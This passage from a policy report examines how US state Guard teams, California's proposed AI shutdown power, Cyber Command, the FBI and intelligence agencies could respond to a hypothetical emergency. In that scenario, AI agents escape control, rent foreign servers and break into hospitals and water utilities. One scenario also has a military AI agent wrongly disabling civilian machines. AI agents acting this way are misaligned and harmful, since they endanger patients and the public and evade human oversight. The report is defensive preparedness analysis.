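Governors now seem to call on these teams more readily. In Saint Paul, the governor's order came four days after detection. When ransomware hit Winona County on 6 April 2026, Governor Walz signed Minnesota's *Emergency Executive Order 26-06* (2026) the next day, on almost the same terms as the Saint Paul order. It was the county's second attack that year, and CBS News' *Minnesota National Guard deployed to help Winona County after cyberattack* reports that the county thought a different criminal was responsible. In October 2026 Nebraska's governor authorised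 similar help for North Platte and Lincoln County, where an incident had disrupted phones and closed offices, according to DysruptionHub's *Cyber incident closes offices, disrupts North Platte and Lincoln County phones* (2026).

### How ready the teams are

The Guard practises regularly. Cyber Shield, the Defense Department's largest unclassified cyber defence exercise, brought together more than 1,000 people from 44 states and territories in July 2026, according to the New Hampshire National Guard. They defended against a simulated attack on electrical power. Announcements like this report attendance and the skills people practised, but not how many attackers the teams caught or how long it took, so they are evidence of effort more than of readiness.

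Practice working under civilians may matter as much as technical skill. Nebraska's Cyber Tatanka exercise began as a military-led event and is now civilian-led, according to the U.S. Army's *Nebraska Guard strengthens defenses in Cyber Tatanka 2026*. Civilian leadership is closer to how the real deployments have worked.

Official reviews are less encouraging, but most are old. In 2016, for example, GAO criticized the Defense Department for its incomplete record of Guard cyber skills. More recently, the National Guard Association of the United States, which lobbies for the Guard, asked for better cyber training, more full-time staff and a response team in every state (NGAUS (2025)). The association has an interest in asking for more money, but its requests fit Minnesota's figures, which show only four full-time staff.

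The rules for calling up the Guard can also delay a response. Minnesota calls up the Guard only as a last resort, when civil resources have run out and companies can't supply what is needed. This keeps part-time soldiers from being used as a free repair service. But in an AI emergency, a governor who waited for proof that every contractor was busy might wait too long. The state could relax the rule by putting the team on standby as soon as a serious incident began.

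### Would the model work for an AI incident?

The best reason to use state teams is that the governor, an elected civilian, commands them and a local civil body normally leads the response. Calling them up looks much less like preparation for war than a federal military operation would, so it is unlikely to alarm a foreign government. The teams may also know the people they are helping. Minnesota's coordination office recorded more than 200 meetings and other contacts with outside partners in 2024–2025.

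Part-time members bring experience from industry, but calling them up may take them away from defending a hospital or a power company. Saint Paul's chief information security officer was a senior Guard officer and a member of the cyber unit. She sensibly stayed in her city job during the attack, but this left the Guard with one fewer person to send. If 10 members of a 40-person team already work for organisations under attack, the governor has only 30 people to send. States could ask members about their civilian jobs in advance and plan around the answers.

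The teams' skills fit only part of the problem. Minnesota's teams train for ransomware, network weaknesses, hidden intruders and attacks on industrial controls. That training would help a water utility get its pumps running again, but it doesn't cover working out what an AI agent is trying to do. Much of the Guard's work in Saint Paul was installing software that detects suspicious activity on each computer. Somani and colleagues call this kind of safeguard essential but warn that it may be insufficient against an AI system that escapes control.

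A state team also can't reach the source of the problem. In the hospital and water case, a governor couldn't order operations against the rented servers abroad, and the team would have no special access to the developer's logs. The reporting process that Hoefer describes would send developers' warnings to federal officials, so a governor might hear of a warning only if those officials passed it on.

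State teams are therefore good at restoring services but poorly suited to stopping the agents. Two governors could each call up a team on the first morning, without knowing the cause, and send it to hospitals and utilities that agreed to accept help. The states would still need someone else to deal with the AI company.

### California's order N-9-26

California is trying to get that kind of influence over AI companies. *Executive Order N-9-26*, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 18 September 2026, asked for recommendations by 16 November on changing the state's AI safety laws. It told the Government Operations Agency to lead the work and consult the Office of Emergency Services, the state's main emergency agency. The order named four subjects: placing independent auditors inside AI companies, having outsiders verify the companies' safety documents, requiring a "kill switch" for the most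 advanced models, and widening the definition of incidents that companies must report.

According to the text on CounselStack, a 2025 state law already requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents to the emergency office within 15 days of discovering them. If people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. The law counts loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it kills or injures somebody. In the hospital and water case, a developer could find its agents in the logs on the first morning and argue that it had nothing to report yet.

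The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, is dated 16 November, and the governor announced it two days later. It recommends mandatory safety standards with independent testing, power to limit the use of AI to design more powerful AI, and wider incident reporting within 48 hours, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) and CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own agents on 20 July 2026. If the incident had been reportable, the company would have had until 4 August to report it under the present rule, but only until 22 July under the proposed one.

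The most relevant recommendation, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, would let state officials order a developer to shut down a model immediately if they had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of AI. The order would take effect before a court reviewed it, though the developer could ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to choose the least restrictive measure that worked and lift it once the danger passed. The emergency office would then investigate and update its guidance. The test does not require officials to know whether anybody intended the harm, so they could use the power before establishing who was responsible.

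None of this can become law without the legislature's approval, and California has no such shutdown power today. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on both reporting and shutdowns. Even if the state gains that power, a shutdown order could not stop a copy of a model running on someone else's machine abroad.

The proposal could matter well beyond California because, according to Newsom's order, 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are there. If the agents in the hospital and water case depended on one of those companies, the two governors' quickest way to stop them might be to call California officials. The governors would have to persuade those officials that the danger was serious enough, and could get some of the evidence from their Guard teams working inside the hospitals and utilities.

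## What cyber commands may do, and where

A governor's Guard team can clean a hospital's computers but can't operate on a server abroad. US Cyber Command can operate abroad, and it also defends the military's own networks. What it may do in an AI emergency depends on where the agents are running and, for some of its powers, on whether a foreign state is behind them.

### Cyber Command's missions and forces

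The U.S. Code's *Unified combatant command for cyber operations* (2022) makes it Cyber Command's principal mission to direct and coordinate military operations in cyberspace. Its commander, Rudd (2026), in *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*, divides the work into three missions:

- The Cyber National Mission Force defends the country against malicious actors in cyberspace.
- The Cyber Defense Command runs and protects the military's own networks.
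- Four headquarters, led by the Army, Navy, Air Force and Marines, support military commanders around the world.

The Cyber National Mission Force is the part of U.S. Cyber Command most likely to act against AI agents outside military networks. It has about 2,000 people in 39 teams, according to DVIDS's *Cyber National Mission Force conducts change of command* (2026). It is roughly 40 times the size of Minnesota's Guard cyber force but has far more to cover. In 2025 it ran more than two dozen "hunt forward" missions abroad, in which teams search a foreign partner's networks for intruders.

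Cyber Command as a whole carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025 and expected to exceed that in 2026 (Nextgov/FCW, *Cyber Command carried out over 8,000 missions in 2025, director says*, 2026). But Katie Sutton, the assistant secretary of defense for cyber policy, said that "the demand far exceeds the supply we have" (Otto, *Pentagon cyber chief*, 2026). Rudd also considers his forces too small for the threats they face. If CISA asked for a team, it would be competing with military commanders who wanted the same people.

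Orders for operations go from the president through the secretary of defense to Rudd. Sutton (2026) testified to a House committee that she supervises the command's budget, readiness and equipment but does not direct its operations.

### Which powers require a foreign actor

Section 394 of Title 10, *Authorities concerning military cyber operations*, is the broadest of Cyber Command's legal authorities. It directs the secretary of defense to conduct operations in cyberspace, "when appropriately authorized", to defend the United States and its allies. It mentions responding to a foreign power only as an example. Two later laws are narrower.

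| Authority | What must be true | Would it cover agents that nobody directs? |
|---|---|---|
| 10 U.S.C. 394 | Somebody with the power to approve the operation has done so | Arguably yes |
| Section 1642 of the 2019 defence authorisation act | Russia, China, North Korea or Iran is conducting an "active, systematic, and ongoing campaign" of attacks on the US government or people | No |
| Section 1511 of the 2023 act | Any foreign power is conducting such a campaign against the government or critical infrastructure | No |
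| National Security Presidential Memorandum 13 (2018) | Classified | Unclear |

"Foreign power" is a technical term from surveillance law. It covers foreign governments, organisations they control and international terrorist groups, but not ordinary criminal gangs. The definition doesn't depend on where a server is, so agents running in China would not satisfy section 1642 unless China was conducting the attacks. Even an attack by China might not qualify at first, because the section requires a campaign and one incident may not amount to one.

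An AI system without a sponsor therefore falls outside the two laws that most clearly support action abroad. That doesn't make action illegal, because section 1642 expressly preserves the secretary's other powers, and the president could rely on section 394 or claim constitutional power to protect the country. But section 394 does not itself authorise any particular operation, so the decision would depend on presidential policy that the public can't read.

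Section 394 also treats clandestine cyber operations as traditional military activity. This exempts them from the rules on covert action, under which the president must approve each operation in a written finding. The definition of a clandestine operation refers mainly to hostilities, attacks and malicious activity, so lawyers might argue over whether it covers an operation against a malfunctioning AI agent. Congress generally learns of a sensitive operation afterwards, through a written notice due within 48 hours.

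### Who approves an operation

Memorandum 13 let the Defense Department start some cyber operations without prior White House approval, according to PubKGroup's *Cybersecurity, Privacy, & AI*. The Biden administration reviewed the memorandum. The second Trump administration planned to re-examine it along with Directive 41, according to Briefly's *Trump admin to revisit bedrock cyber policies as it implements new strategy*, which summarises a Nextgov/FCW report. No result appears to be public.

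Delegated approval saves time, which would be valuable if AI agents were spreading from a foreign server. It could also let the secretary of defense approve a strike on that server while the FBI is still trying to learn who rented it. The memorandum may require the department to consult the FBI first, but outsiders can't check whether it does.

The March 2026 Cyber Strategy for America gives Cyber Command what Rudd calls "additional operational latitude", a term he does not define. DiMolfetta (2026), in *Pentagon cyber strategy expected as soon as next week, sources say*, reports that a separate Pentagon strategy, due in September, would emphasise offensive operations and AI. It is unclear whether the Pentagon has issued it.

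The clearest change of 2026 is an August memorandum that lets vetted US firms run offensive cyber operations against foreign criminal groups, but not against state-directed hackers, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *US memo lets private firms run offensive cyber operations*. An official from the Justice Department and one from Homeland Security oversee the programme, as Paul, Weiss' *White House Establishes Program* explains. The government must also approve operations in writing, according to the law firm Wiley's *Navigating the New Presidential Memorandum on Transnational Cyber Enabled Crime*.

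These firms could help if a criminal gang was running the agents in the hospital and water case. But officials would first have to rule out that a state was running the agents or that they were misbehaving autonomously, so the programme would be of little help before attribution.

### Agents on military networks

Cyber Command has the most freedom on the military's own networks. If the agents got into an Army hospital's records system, commanders could disconnect it, cancel passwords and remove the agents without a warrant or anyone's permission. They would not need to know who was responsible.

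Under a presidential memorandum of June 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) can issue emergency directives for "national security systems", the government's most sensitive networks, including those that civil agencies run (Norris, *Trump Signs NSPM-12, Overhauling Cybersecurity Rules for National Security Systems*). It could tell a civil department to secure such a system against the agents, but the power would not extend to a city water utility.

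### Agents on private servers in the United States

Sections 1642 and 1511 apply only to "foreign cyberspace". Section 394 has no such limit, but the Posse Comitatus Act and the owner's constitutional rights restrict what soldiers can do to a private server in Ohio. Cyber Command could help if the owner agreed and a civil agency requested support. Otherwise, the FBI would normally get a warrant.

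The FBI has used warrants to delete malicious code from private computers without asking each owner first. The Justice Department's announcements of three such operations give these figures:

| Operation | What the FBI removed | US computers cleaned | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Exchange, announced April 2021 | Web shells, which let hackers control email servers remotely | Hundreds | The original security flaws and any other malicious code |
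| KV botnet, announced January 2024 | Code that Chinese state hackers had put on home and small-office routers | Hundreds | Old routers that hackers could infect again after a restart |
| PlugX, announced January 2025 | A spying program used by hackers working for China | About 4,258 | Infected computers in other countries |

In the Exchange operation, the FBI sent a command through each web shell that made the server delete the shell. For PlugX, French police and the security company Sekoia had found a command that made the program delete itself, and the FBI tested the command before using it.

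A warrant requires evidence of a crime, but not a finding that a foreign state committed it. Break-ins at several hospitals would easily justify suspecting a crime on the first morning.

Under the court rules, one judge can approve remote access to damaged computers across the country if they are in five or more federal court districts. The two states in the hospital and water case might have fewer than five between them, so the FBI might need a warrant in each district unless the AI agents had hidden where the computers were.

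Speed is a bigger concern. Microsoft disclosed the Exchange flaws on 2 March 2021, and the FBI didn't start removing web shells until April. The PlugX operation took nine warrants and about five months. A judge can approve a warrant within hours, so much of the delay probably came from finding the infected machines and testing a safe command. AI agents might not have a command that deletes them, and they could return to a cleaned computer through the same flaw. The cloud company could usually suspend its servers more quickly, leaving the FBI to clean up machines whose owners couldn't be found.

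The FBI is expanding this work. Its September 2026 cyber strategy includes court-authorised tools for remote disruption and AI agents subject to human review, according to Mondaq's *Declassified* (2026). The strategy also adopts a "best athlete" model, which assigns each phase of an operation to the partner with the most suitable legal powers, access or skills. Cyber Command could therefore lead an operation against foreign servers while the FBI handled American ones, but the model is not a reason for Cyber Command to lead the whole response.

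### Servers in allied and rival states

If the rented servers were in an allied country, the simplest course would be to call its government. Local police could probably seize the servers or persuade the provider to suspend them, and they might already be investigating. A hunt forward team could help, but only if that government invited it.

Cyber Command may be technically able to disable an ally's server without asking, but doing so could destroy evidence and damage trust. In 2016, when Cyber Command wanted to delete Islamic State propaganda from servers in several countries, American agencies argued over whether to warn the host governments first. An AI emergency would leave less time to argue, so the United States would do better to agree with close allies beforehand on whom to call and how long to wait.

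If the server were in a rival state, that state's government might ignore a call from the United States or use it to learn what the United States knew. Cyber Command's abilities would be most useful there, but the risk of escalation would also be greatest. Cyber Command would also need a way into the server. It or the NSA may already have access to important military networks abroad, but either is unlikely to have access to a recently rented commercial server. AI tools could shorten the search for a flaw in the server's security, though nobody has published evidence of how quickly Cyber Command could find one.

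The legal case for acting is weakest when the rival had nothing to do with the agents. The president could try to justify a brief shutdown under section 394 and the international plea of necessity, both of which leave much to interpretation. If officials blamed the rival, they could invoke sections 1642 and 1511, which is another reason they might favour a foreign explanation too early.

### How long a disruption lasts

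The best-known military operation against criminal infrastructure suggests that such operations may have only a short effect. In 2020 TrickBot was a network of at least a million infected computers that Russian-speaking criminals used to steal money and deliver ransomware. US officials feared it could disrupt the November election. On 22 September and 1 October somebody sent infected computers a false update that cut them off from the criminals' control servers. The Washington Post reported, citing four unnamed US officials, that Cyber Command was responsible. The officials did not expect the operation to destroy the network permanently.

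Microsoft attacked the same network in October with a court order and help from internet providers. By 18 October it had disabled 120 of 128 control servers, including 58 of the 59 that the criminals tried to add after the takedown began. But ten days later the FBI, CISA and the health department warned hospitals of an "increased and imminent" ransomware threat involving TrickBot. The network survived in some form until early 2022.

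The two operations overlapped, so it is hard to tell how much each achieved. They may have protected the election by keeping the criminals busy. But the human criminals started replacing their servers within days, and AI agents that could rent servers themselves might do it within minutes. A strike on foreign servers in the hospital and water case would give hospitals some time to change their passwords and fix the flaws, but it would achieve little if nobody was ready to use that time.

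The TrickBot operation also shows that Cyber Command can act against a group that isn't a government. Officials have not published the legal basis, but section 1642 alone would probably not have been enough unless they had tied the criminals to the Russian state.

### AI models and agents in military cyber work

Cyber Command and the NSA set up a joint task force in spring 2026 to bring the most capable commercial AI models onto their most secret networks. A Cyber Command officer leads it, and the NSA's AI Security Center supplies most of the technical expertise, according to The Decoder's *US Cyber Command races to deploy AI on top-secret networks*, which relays a Politico report. The immediate reason was that new models could find software flaws faster than the best human hackers.

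Cyber Command doesn't want to depend on one AI supplier, so it is building systems that let it swap one company's model for another's, possibly including a Chinese open-source model, according to Axios' *How Cyber Command is building its AI cyber war playbook* (2026).

Army Cyber Command, which supplies part of Cyber Command's force, is building an "agent workforce". A unit called Task Force Lexington began in April with AI agents for a few jobs, such as data engineering, and has since mapped out an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents, according to MeriTalk (2026). The agents are meant to help run, defend and attack networks. In October the command's head, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, said humans were still in the loop for all the agents' work, but the command would gradually let the agents do more alone.

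The Army's Project Griffin would go further by letting AI respond to intruders on Army networks within limits that a human operator sets. More than 100 companies applied, and the Army planned to announce two winners on 16 October. Such a system could cut off hostile agents before a person reads the first alert, but it could cut off the wrong computers just as fast. Its limits should therefore probably be tightest where a military network connects to civilian services.

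### When the responder's own AI is a suspect

Military use of AI creates a conflict of interest when AI may have caused the emergency. If the agents in the hospital and water case used the same developer's model as Cyber Command, the safest step might be for the developer to suspend the model for everyone. Cyber Command might resist because it would lose a tool it needed that day. It would also be questioning a company whose cooperation it relied on. Models on secret networks probably run as separate copies, which would keep working after a public shutdown, but they could share whatever flaw had caused the harm.

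Swapping models reduces this dependence if the replacement is ready and the staff have practised with it. It also gives the command more suppliers to check. Sutton warned Congress that AI models are vulnerable at every point in their supply chains, from training data to deployment.

DefenseScoop reports that Army Cyber Command has "purposely" avoided commercial frontier models. This weakens its ties to the big developers, but it also means the Army would hold much of the evidence if one of its agents went wrong. For example, an Army agent might mistake a water utility's traffic for an attack and start disabling the machines that sent it. The Army and the utility would each believe they were under attack, and the military specialists called in to help might work for the command that owned the agent.

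In Eubank's description, an agent that makes a mistake is shown the right way and "re-trains itself". This is sensible in normal work, but after a serious incident, retraining could erase the version that investigators need to examine.

No published rule appears to deal with these conflicts. As a precaution, the FBI could ask military commands to search their agents' logs when it asks private developers to do the same. Commands could also store copies of those logs, and of each version of an agent, with an office outside the chain of command, such as the department's inspector general. If the logs contained evidence that a command's own agents were involved, its specialists could still help repair the damage, but someone else should judge the cause.

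### One officer in charge of two organisations

Rudd also heads the NSA, which intercepts foreign communications and protects sensitive government systems. Each head of Cyber Command has also led the NSA since 2010. The arrangement was meant to last only while Cyber Command grew, according to MeriTalk's *Rudd Vows Review of NSA-CYBERCOM Tie*.

The main argument for keeping one leader for both the NSA and Cyber Command is speed. The NSA may know how to get into a server that Cyber Command wants to disable, but it could lose a source if the server is disabled. A single leader can weigh both interests and decide, whereas two might have to take the dispute to the secretary of defense. Rudd, who has an interest in defending his own position, says the arrangement lets him decide "at the speed of war". A 2022 review led by retired general Joseph Dunford also favoured keeping the two jobs together.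 Separating the organisations would also be expensive because they share staff and facilities.

Those who want a split argue that the two jobs are too much for one person and that their aims differ, because spies want to keep watching a target that a military commander may want to destroy. A single leader could favour one side without anyone outside noticing. A vacancy also leaves both organisations without a permanent head, as happened for almost a year after Trump dismissed General Timothy Haugh in April 2025.

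An AI emergency adds a more specific objection to having one officer lead both the NSA and Cyber Command. The NSA might supply the best evidence that a foreign state was directing the agents, and Cyber Command might propose the operation against that state. The officer would then be vouching for the evidence and offering to act on it, so even if he were honest, he would have less reason to look for mistakes. Giving each organisation its own leader would only partly solve this, because both would still belong to the Defense Department. It would be simpler to have the FBI and the director of national intelligence's staff review the evidence before the president approved a strike.

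Congress has made it difficult to separate Cyber Command from the National Security Agency. It had already required Cyber Command to have its own command systems and tools before a split. The 2026 defence authorisation act also bars spending that would "reduce or diminish" the commander's responsibilities, according to The Record's *Trump signs defense bill allocating millions for Cyber Command*. The House Armed Services Committee's *Innovation and Technology Legislative Summary* says the commander's authorities can still be changed if specific conditions are met.

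In September 2026 Rudd began reorganising the NSA into five centres, including one for AI and one for cybersecurity, and gave staff 30 days to carry out the changes. Matishak (2026) reports in *Thorough reorganization at NSA will create five 'mission centers'* that it was unclear how the reorganisation would affect the agency's work with Cyber Command. CISA and the FBI should find out which NSA office now answers urgent questions about foreign servers, since the one they used before September may no longer exist.

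## Secrecy when intelligence agencies lead

Intelligence agencies may learn things about an AI emergency that nobody else knows, but most of the people who could use that information cannot legally read it. Directive 41 gives these agencies a supporting role, under the director of national intelligence, who also chairs the Super Intelligence Force. If one of these agencies led the whole response, its secrecy rules would also affect the repair work.

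### Who classifies a warning and who may read it

The main US rules for classifying information are in Executive Order 13526, which President Obama signed in 2009. Authorised officials classify information as Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much its release would damage national security. An analyst who uses classified material in a new report copies its markings, and the whole report takes the level of its most sensitive paragraph. One sentence about a source can therefore make a page of harmless technical advice Top Secret.

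A person normally needs a security clearance, a signed secrecy agreement and a "need to know" to read classified intelligence. "Need to know" means that the person's job requires that particular information. An agency can also add originator control, a marking that bars others from passing the information on without the agency's permission. For people without clearances, the agency can write an unclassified summary, often called a tearline, that leaves out how it learned the facts.

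The order covers only information that the government owns, produces or controls. An AI developer's logs therefore do not become classified just because they would help explain an emergency, although a government report about them could be classified.

### How a warning would reach a hospital engineer

Suppose that in the hospital and water case, the NSA has access to the files of a foreign intelligence service that is also investigating the agents. The files show that the agents get into hospitals through a flaw in a remote maintenance program, but not who directs them. The times below are invented.

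| Time | What happens | Reason for the delay |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 a.m. | An NSA analyst finds the files | |
| 10:00 a.m. | The NSA sends CISA a Top Secret report with originator control | The analyst has to translate and check the files |
| 10:30 a.m. | A CISA official reads the report | The official has to go to a secure room |
| 11:00 a.m. | CISA asks for a version it can give hospitals | CISA can't pass on the original |
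| 2:00 p.m. | The NSA approves an unclassified summary | Staff have to judge whether it would expose the source |
| 3:30 p.m. | CISA reaches the hospital's engineer | CISA has to find out who uses the program and whom to call |
| 5:00 p.m. | The engineer disconnects the program | She has to check that the call is genuine and that patients will be safe |

Secrecy directly accounts for about four of the eight hours. It probably also lengthens the last step, because the engineer can't see the evidence. If the agents were reaching two more hospitals an hour, they would reach eight more in those four hours.

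An AI developer might lose even more time. If the foreign files named the customer account that started the agents, the developer could use the name to find the right logs in minutes. But the NSA might withhold the name from the developer so that the foreign service wouldn't realise somebody was reading its files. The developer would then have to search every customer's logs.

An intelligence lead could shorten the wait for a summary, since the agency that owned the secret could release it without a request from CISA. But that agency would lose the source if it released too much, so it might be more cautious. A civil lead would not solve this problem by itself, because CISA cannot override originator control.

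### What secrecy protects

An intelligence source is often worth more than a single warning based on it. If a warning led a foreign intelligence service to close off the NSA's access at noon, American officials would not learn what that service discovered in the evening, which might include who was directing the AI agents.

Secrecy about an unpatched flaw keeps other attackers from using it. Even a fix can help attackers work out what the flaw was, and ExecutiveGov reports that CISA has said AI is shortening the time they need to do so. Defenders are often slower. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds warned in November 2026 that testing and installing patches can take "weeks or months". It therefore makes sense to tell affected organisations about a flaw privately before announcing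 it publicly.

Officials also want to keep some model capabilities secret. A June 2026 executive order directed three departments to develop a classified process for measuring advanced AI models' cyber abilities, according to a statement by Representative Andy Ogles on EIN Presswire. At a hearing transcribed in *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026), Ogles said that about 50 large companies had received access to a model judged too dangerous for public release. A small water utility was unlikely to be among them. Ogles wants CISA to use the government's early access to such models to produce practical guidance for infrastructure operators, which would give the utility some of the benefit without the model.

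Keeping a flaw secret can also backfire. The Washington Post reported that the NSA used a flaw in Microsoft Windows for more than five years and told Microsoft about it only after someone had stolen the agency's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a fix in March 2017. In May, the WannaCry ransomware used the same flaw to disrupt at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service trusts in England. Many trusts had not installed the fix by then, so earlier disclosure would have helped them only if they had used the extra time to install it.

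### Salt Typhoon and other cases of slow or partial disclosure

Salt Typhoon, a Chinese state-linked hacking group, broke into American telephone companies. The FBI and CISA said in October 2024 that they had notified affected companies immediately after identifying the activity. On 3 December they published advice on defending networks. Later that month the White House announced that a ninth company had found the hackers after receiving government guidance on how to look for them. This suggests that sharing technical details more widely can reveal victims the government doesn't know about.

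Individual customers learned much less. By late November 2024 the FBI had notified fewer than 150 people, according to the Washington Post. NBC News reported in December that most people whose call records the hackers had stolen had not been notified and probably never would be. Phone companies were partly responsible for that decision, so intelligence secrecy only partly explains why customers weren't told.

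Salt Typhoon also spent most of 2024 inside the network of one state's Army National Guard. The public learned of this in July 2025, after a transparency group obtained a Homeland Security memo through a records request. According to the memo, the hackers had collected data exchanged with Guard networks in every other state. A governor would need to know about such a breach before sending a Guard cyber team to a hospital.

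Official reviews have found problems with routine threat sharing too. CISA runs an automated system that exchanges technical indicators of attacks with companies and other agencies. In 2020 the Homeland Security inspector general found that the information often lacked the context recipients needed to act on it. A second review, in 2024, found that the number of indicators shared had fallen by 93% between 2020 and 2022, partly because an important federal agency had stopped contributing over security concerns.

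Secrecy also makes attribution harder to check. In December 2014 the FBI blamed North Korea for a cyberattack on Sony Pictures but withheld some of its evidence to protect sources. Several outside experts doubted the finding. In September 2018 prosecutors announced charges against a North Korean programmer and published a detailed account that supported the FBI's finding, but for almost four years outsiders had had little way to check it. Kaspersky's researchers, by contrast, could expose the forged clue in Olympic Destroyer because they had the malicious program itself.

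Explaining an event to only a few people can damage trust even when no spy is involved. After the closed briefings on the November 2026 outages, Democrats still complained that the administration had been slow to explain the outages clearly, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

### Getting a warning out in time

Executive Order 13526 has an emergency exception that lets an agency head or designee disclose classified information to people without clearances when there is an imminent threat to life. The exception covers information under originator control, and the agency that produced the information normally learns of the disclosure within 72 hours. In the example above, a designated CISA official could have called the hospital at 10:30, though CISA would still have had to find the right engineer. The exception suits an AI emergency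 well because officials can use it without knowing the cause. Its weakness is that an official has to be willing to risk a valuable source during a crisis.

A separate duty to warn is less useful. Under a 2015 directive, intelligence agencies that learn of a specific threat to kill, seriously injure or kidnap people must generally warn the people threatened. But the threat has to be intentional, so the duty might not apply if AI agents were malfunctioning or acting on their own.

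Agencies could also write the unclassified version first. If analysts kept the technical facts separate from the source, CISA could send out those facts within minutes, and people with clearances could receive the secret details later.

Giving more people in industry security clearances would help, but background checks usually take months, and a cleared hospital executive still can't repeat a secret to the uncleared engineer who has to act on it. Governors can receive classified information without a background check, but their emergency staff can't. Representative Josh Gottheimer has argued that outside organisations that test AI models lack the clearances and capacity to replace government reviews, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. His bill would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA might then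 know the most about a misbehaving model, so it would need a way to share what it knew with civil responders.

Congress provides another check. By law, the president must keep the intelligence committees "fully and currently informed", and members don't need clearances. But members who hear a secret can't pass it on to a hospital, and they can report only what agencies have found out. A June 2026 bill would require developers to report dangerous AI incidents to the Commerce Department within seven days, according to Gladewater Mirror's *Moran introduces AI Incident Reporting Act to keep tabs on artificial intelligence*. The department would then have 48 hours to tell congressional leaders about the most serious ones. Those deadlines are short enough for oversight but too long to help contain an incident.

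Officials may not classify information to hide "violations of law, inefficiency, or administrative error" or to avoid embarrassment. This rule is hard to enforce because outsiders can't challenge a document they don't know exists. Officials with access can object, but the agency has 60 days to give its first response.

In 1948 an Air Force bomber crashed in Georgia while testing secret equipment. The widows of three civilians on board sued, and the Air Force refused to release the accident report. The Supreme Court upheld the refusal in *United States v. Reynolds* (1953) without reading the report. When the report became public decades later, it described poor maintenance and revealed little about the equipment. Without an effective check, a government whose own AI agents had caused an accident might be tempted to withhold the report too.

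### The Cyber Safety Review Board

An independent investigation can check an official explanation after the emergency. The United States had a body for this, the Cyber Safety Review Board, which the Department of Homeland Security set up in 2022. Its members were government officials and private experts, and it could not compel anyone to give evidence. It examined a flaw in the widely used Log4j software, the hacking group Lapsus$ and the 2023 theft of emails from Microsoft Exchange accounts, as Gizmodo notes.

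The most impressive review was the one on Exchange, which concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the breach. It also revealed that Microsoft had published a probable cause in September 2023 that it could not support, and had corrected the statement only after the board questioned it repeatedly. An AI developer could make a similar mistake about why its agents misbehaved, and the public would probably not find out if no outsider could question the company.

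The board had weaknesses too. Some members worked for competitors of the companies they might investigate, so they had to recuse themselves from some cases. The board also never reviewed the SolarWinds breach, although Biden's order creating it had named that as its first task.

The board began investigating Salt Typhoon in late 2024, according to Cybersecurity Dive. On 20 January 2025, the day Trump returned to office, the Department of Homeland Security removed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board. The Record's *Trump administration dismisses members of all DHS advisory panels, including CSRB* reports that the department said it wanted to end the "misuse of resources" and focus on national security. Republican Mark Green said the new leadership should be free to decide the board's future, while Democrat Bennie Thompson feared that Trump would fill it with loyalists.

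A new administration can reasonably choose its own advisers, but the department could have let the members finish a review already under way. Four Democratic senators later asked for the board's return, according to ExecutiveGov's *Senators Call for Reestablishment of Cyber Attack Investigation Group*. The department does not appear to have appointed new members or published a Salt Typhoon report.

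### The ROOT CAUSE Act and Markey's alternative

On 18 November 2026 Representatives Morgan Luttrell, a Republican, and Ritchie Torres, a Democrat, introduced the ROOT CAUSE Act. It would create a National Cyber and AI Investigations Board inside CISA to find the causes of major incidents and recommend ways to prevent them. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Lawmakers Propose CISA Board to Review Major Cyber Incidents*, the bill includes rules on conflicts of interest, access to information and the protection of sensitive material. The board would publish its criteria for choosing cases and open an investigation only by majority vote.

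The board could not regulate companies or impose penalties, and its findings would not make anyone legally liable. That might encourage companies to be frank. But published summaries mention no power to demand documents, so a developer that feared lawsuits or bad publicity might refuse to cooperate.

The board's place inside CISA is a more serious problem. If CISA had waited hours to pass on the warning about the maintenance program, the board would be investigating its own agency. Congress could more easily protect a board with its own statute than one that existed only by executive order, but an administration could still leave seats empty or delay reports.

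Senator Edward Markey had introduced a stronger version in September. His bill would create an independent Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations that could subpoena evidence and would have to publish its findings, according to ExecutiveGov's *Cybersecurity Bill Seeks Independent Cyber Incident Probe*. SC Media's *New bill proposes federal board to investigate AI-driven cyberattacks* reports that the president would appoint the board's five members and the Senate would confirm them. The board would also study near misses and failures in the government's response.

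Markey's board would cover federal civilian systems and systems outside the federal government. It might therefore be unable to investigate an AI agent that went wrong on a military network, unless the agent also damaged something civilian. Both bills will lapse if they don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, though their supporters can reintroduce them.

### The Pentagon's Super Intelligence Office

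An agency can withhold information without classifying it. The Pentagon recently renamed its Chief Digital and AI Office the Super Intelligence Office, after Trump ordered agencies to use his preferred term. The office supplies AI tools across the armed forces and runs the Maven Smart System, which helps commanders analyse intelligence and direct operations. Vincent (2026), in *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*, reports that the office's redesigned website names only two leaders and has dropped details of its structure and priorities. Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who directs Maven.

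Savan Kong, a former Pentagon official who now runs an AI company, told Vincent that the director's identity "isn't a minor detail". A former military official warned that a lack of transparency could let people misuse AI. Neither pointed to an example of harm, and the gaps may be temporary, since an unnamed source said several senior posts were vacant. But the missing names would matter in an emergency, because if the FBI suspected that a military AI system had caused the failures at the hospitals, it would need to know whom to ask for the logs.

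### Would a civil lead be more open?

Civil agencies withhold information too. In 2022, CISA commissioned an unclassified report on weaknesses in American phone networks and kept it from the public. In April 2025, Senator Ron Wyden blocked a vote on Trump's nominee to run the agency to try to get the report released. In July, the Senate passed a bill ordering CISA to publish the report, and CISA said it would release it.

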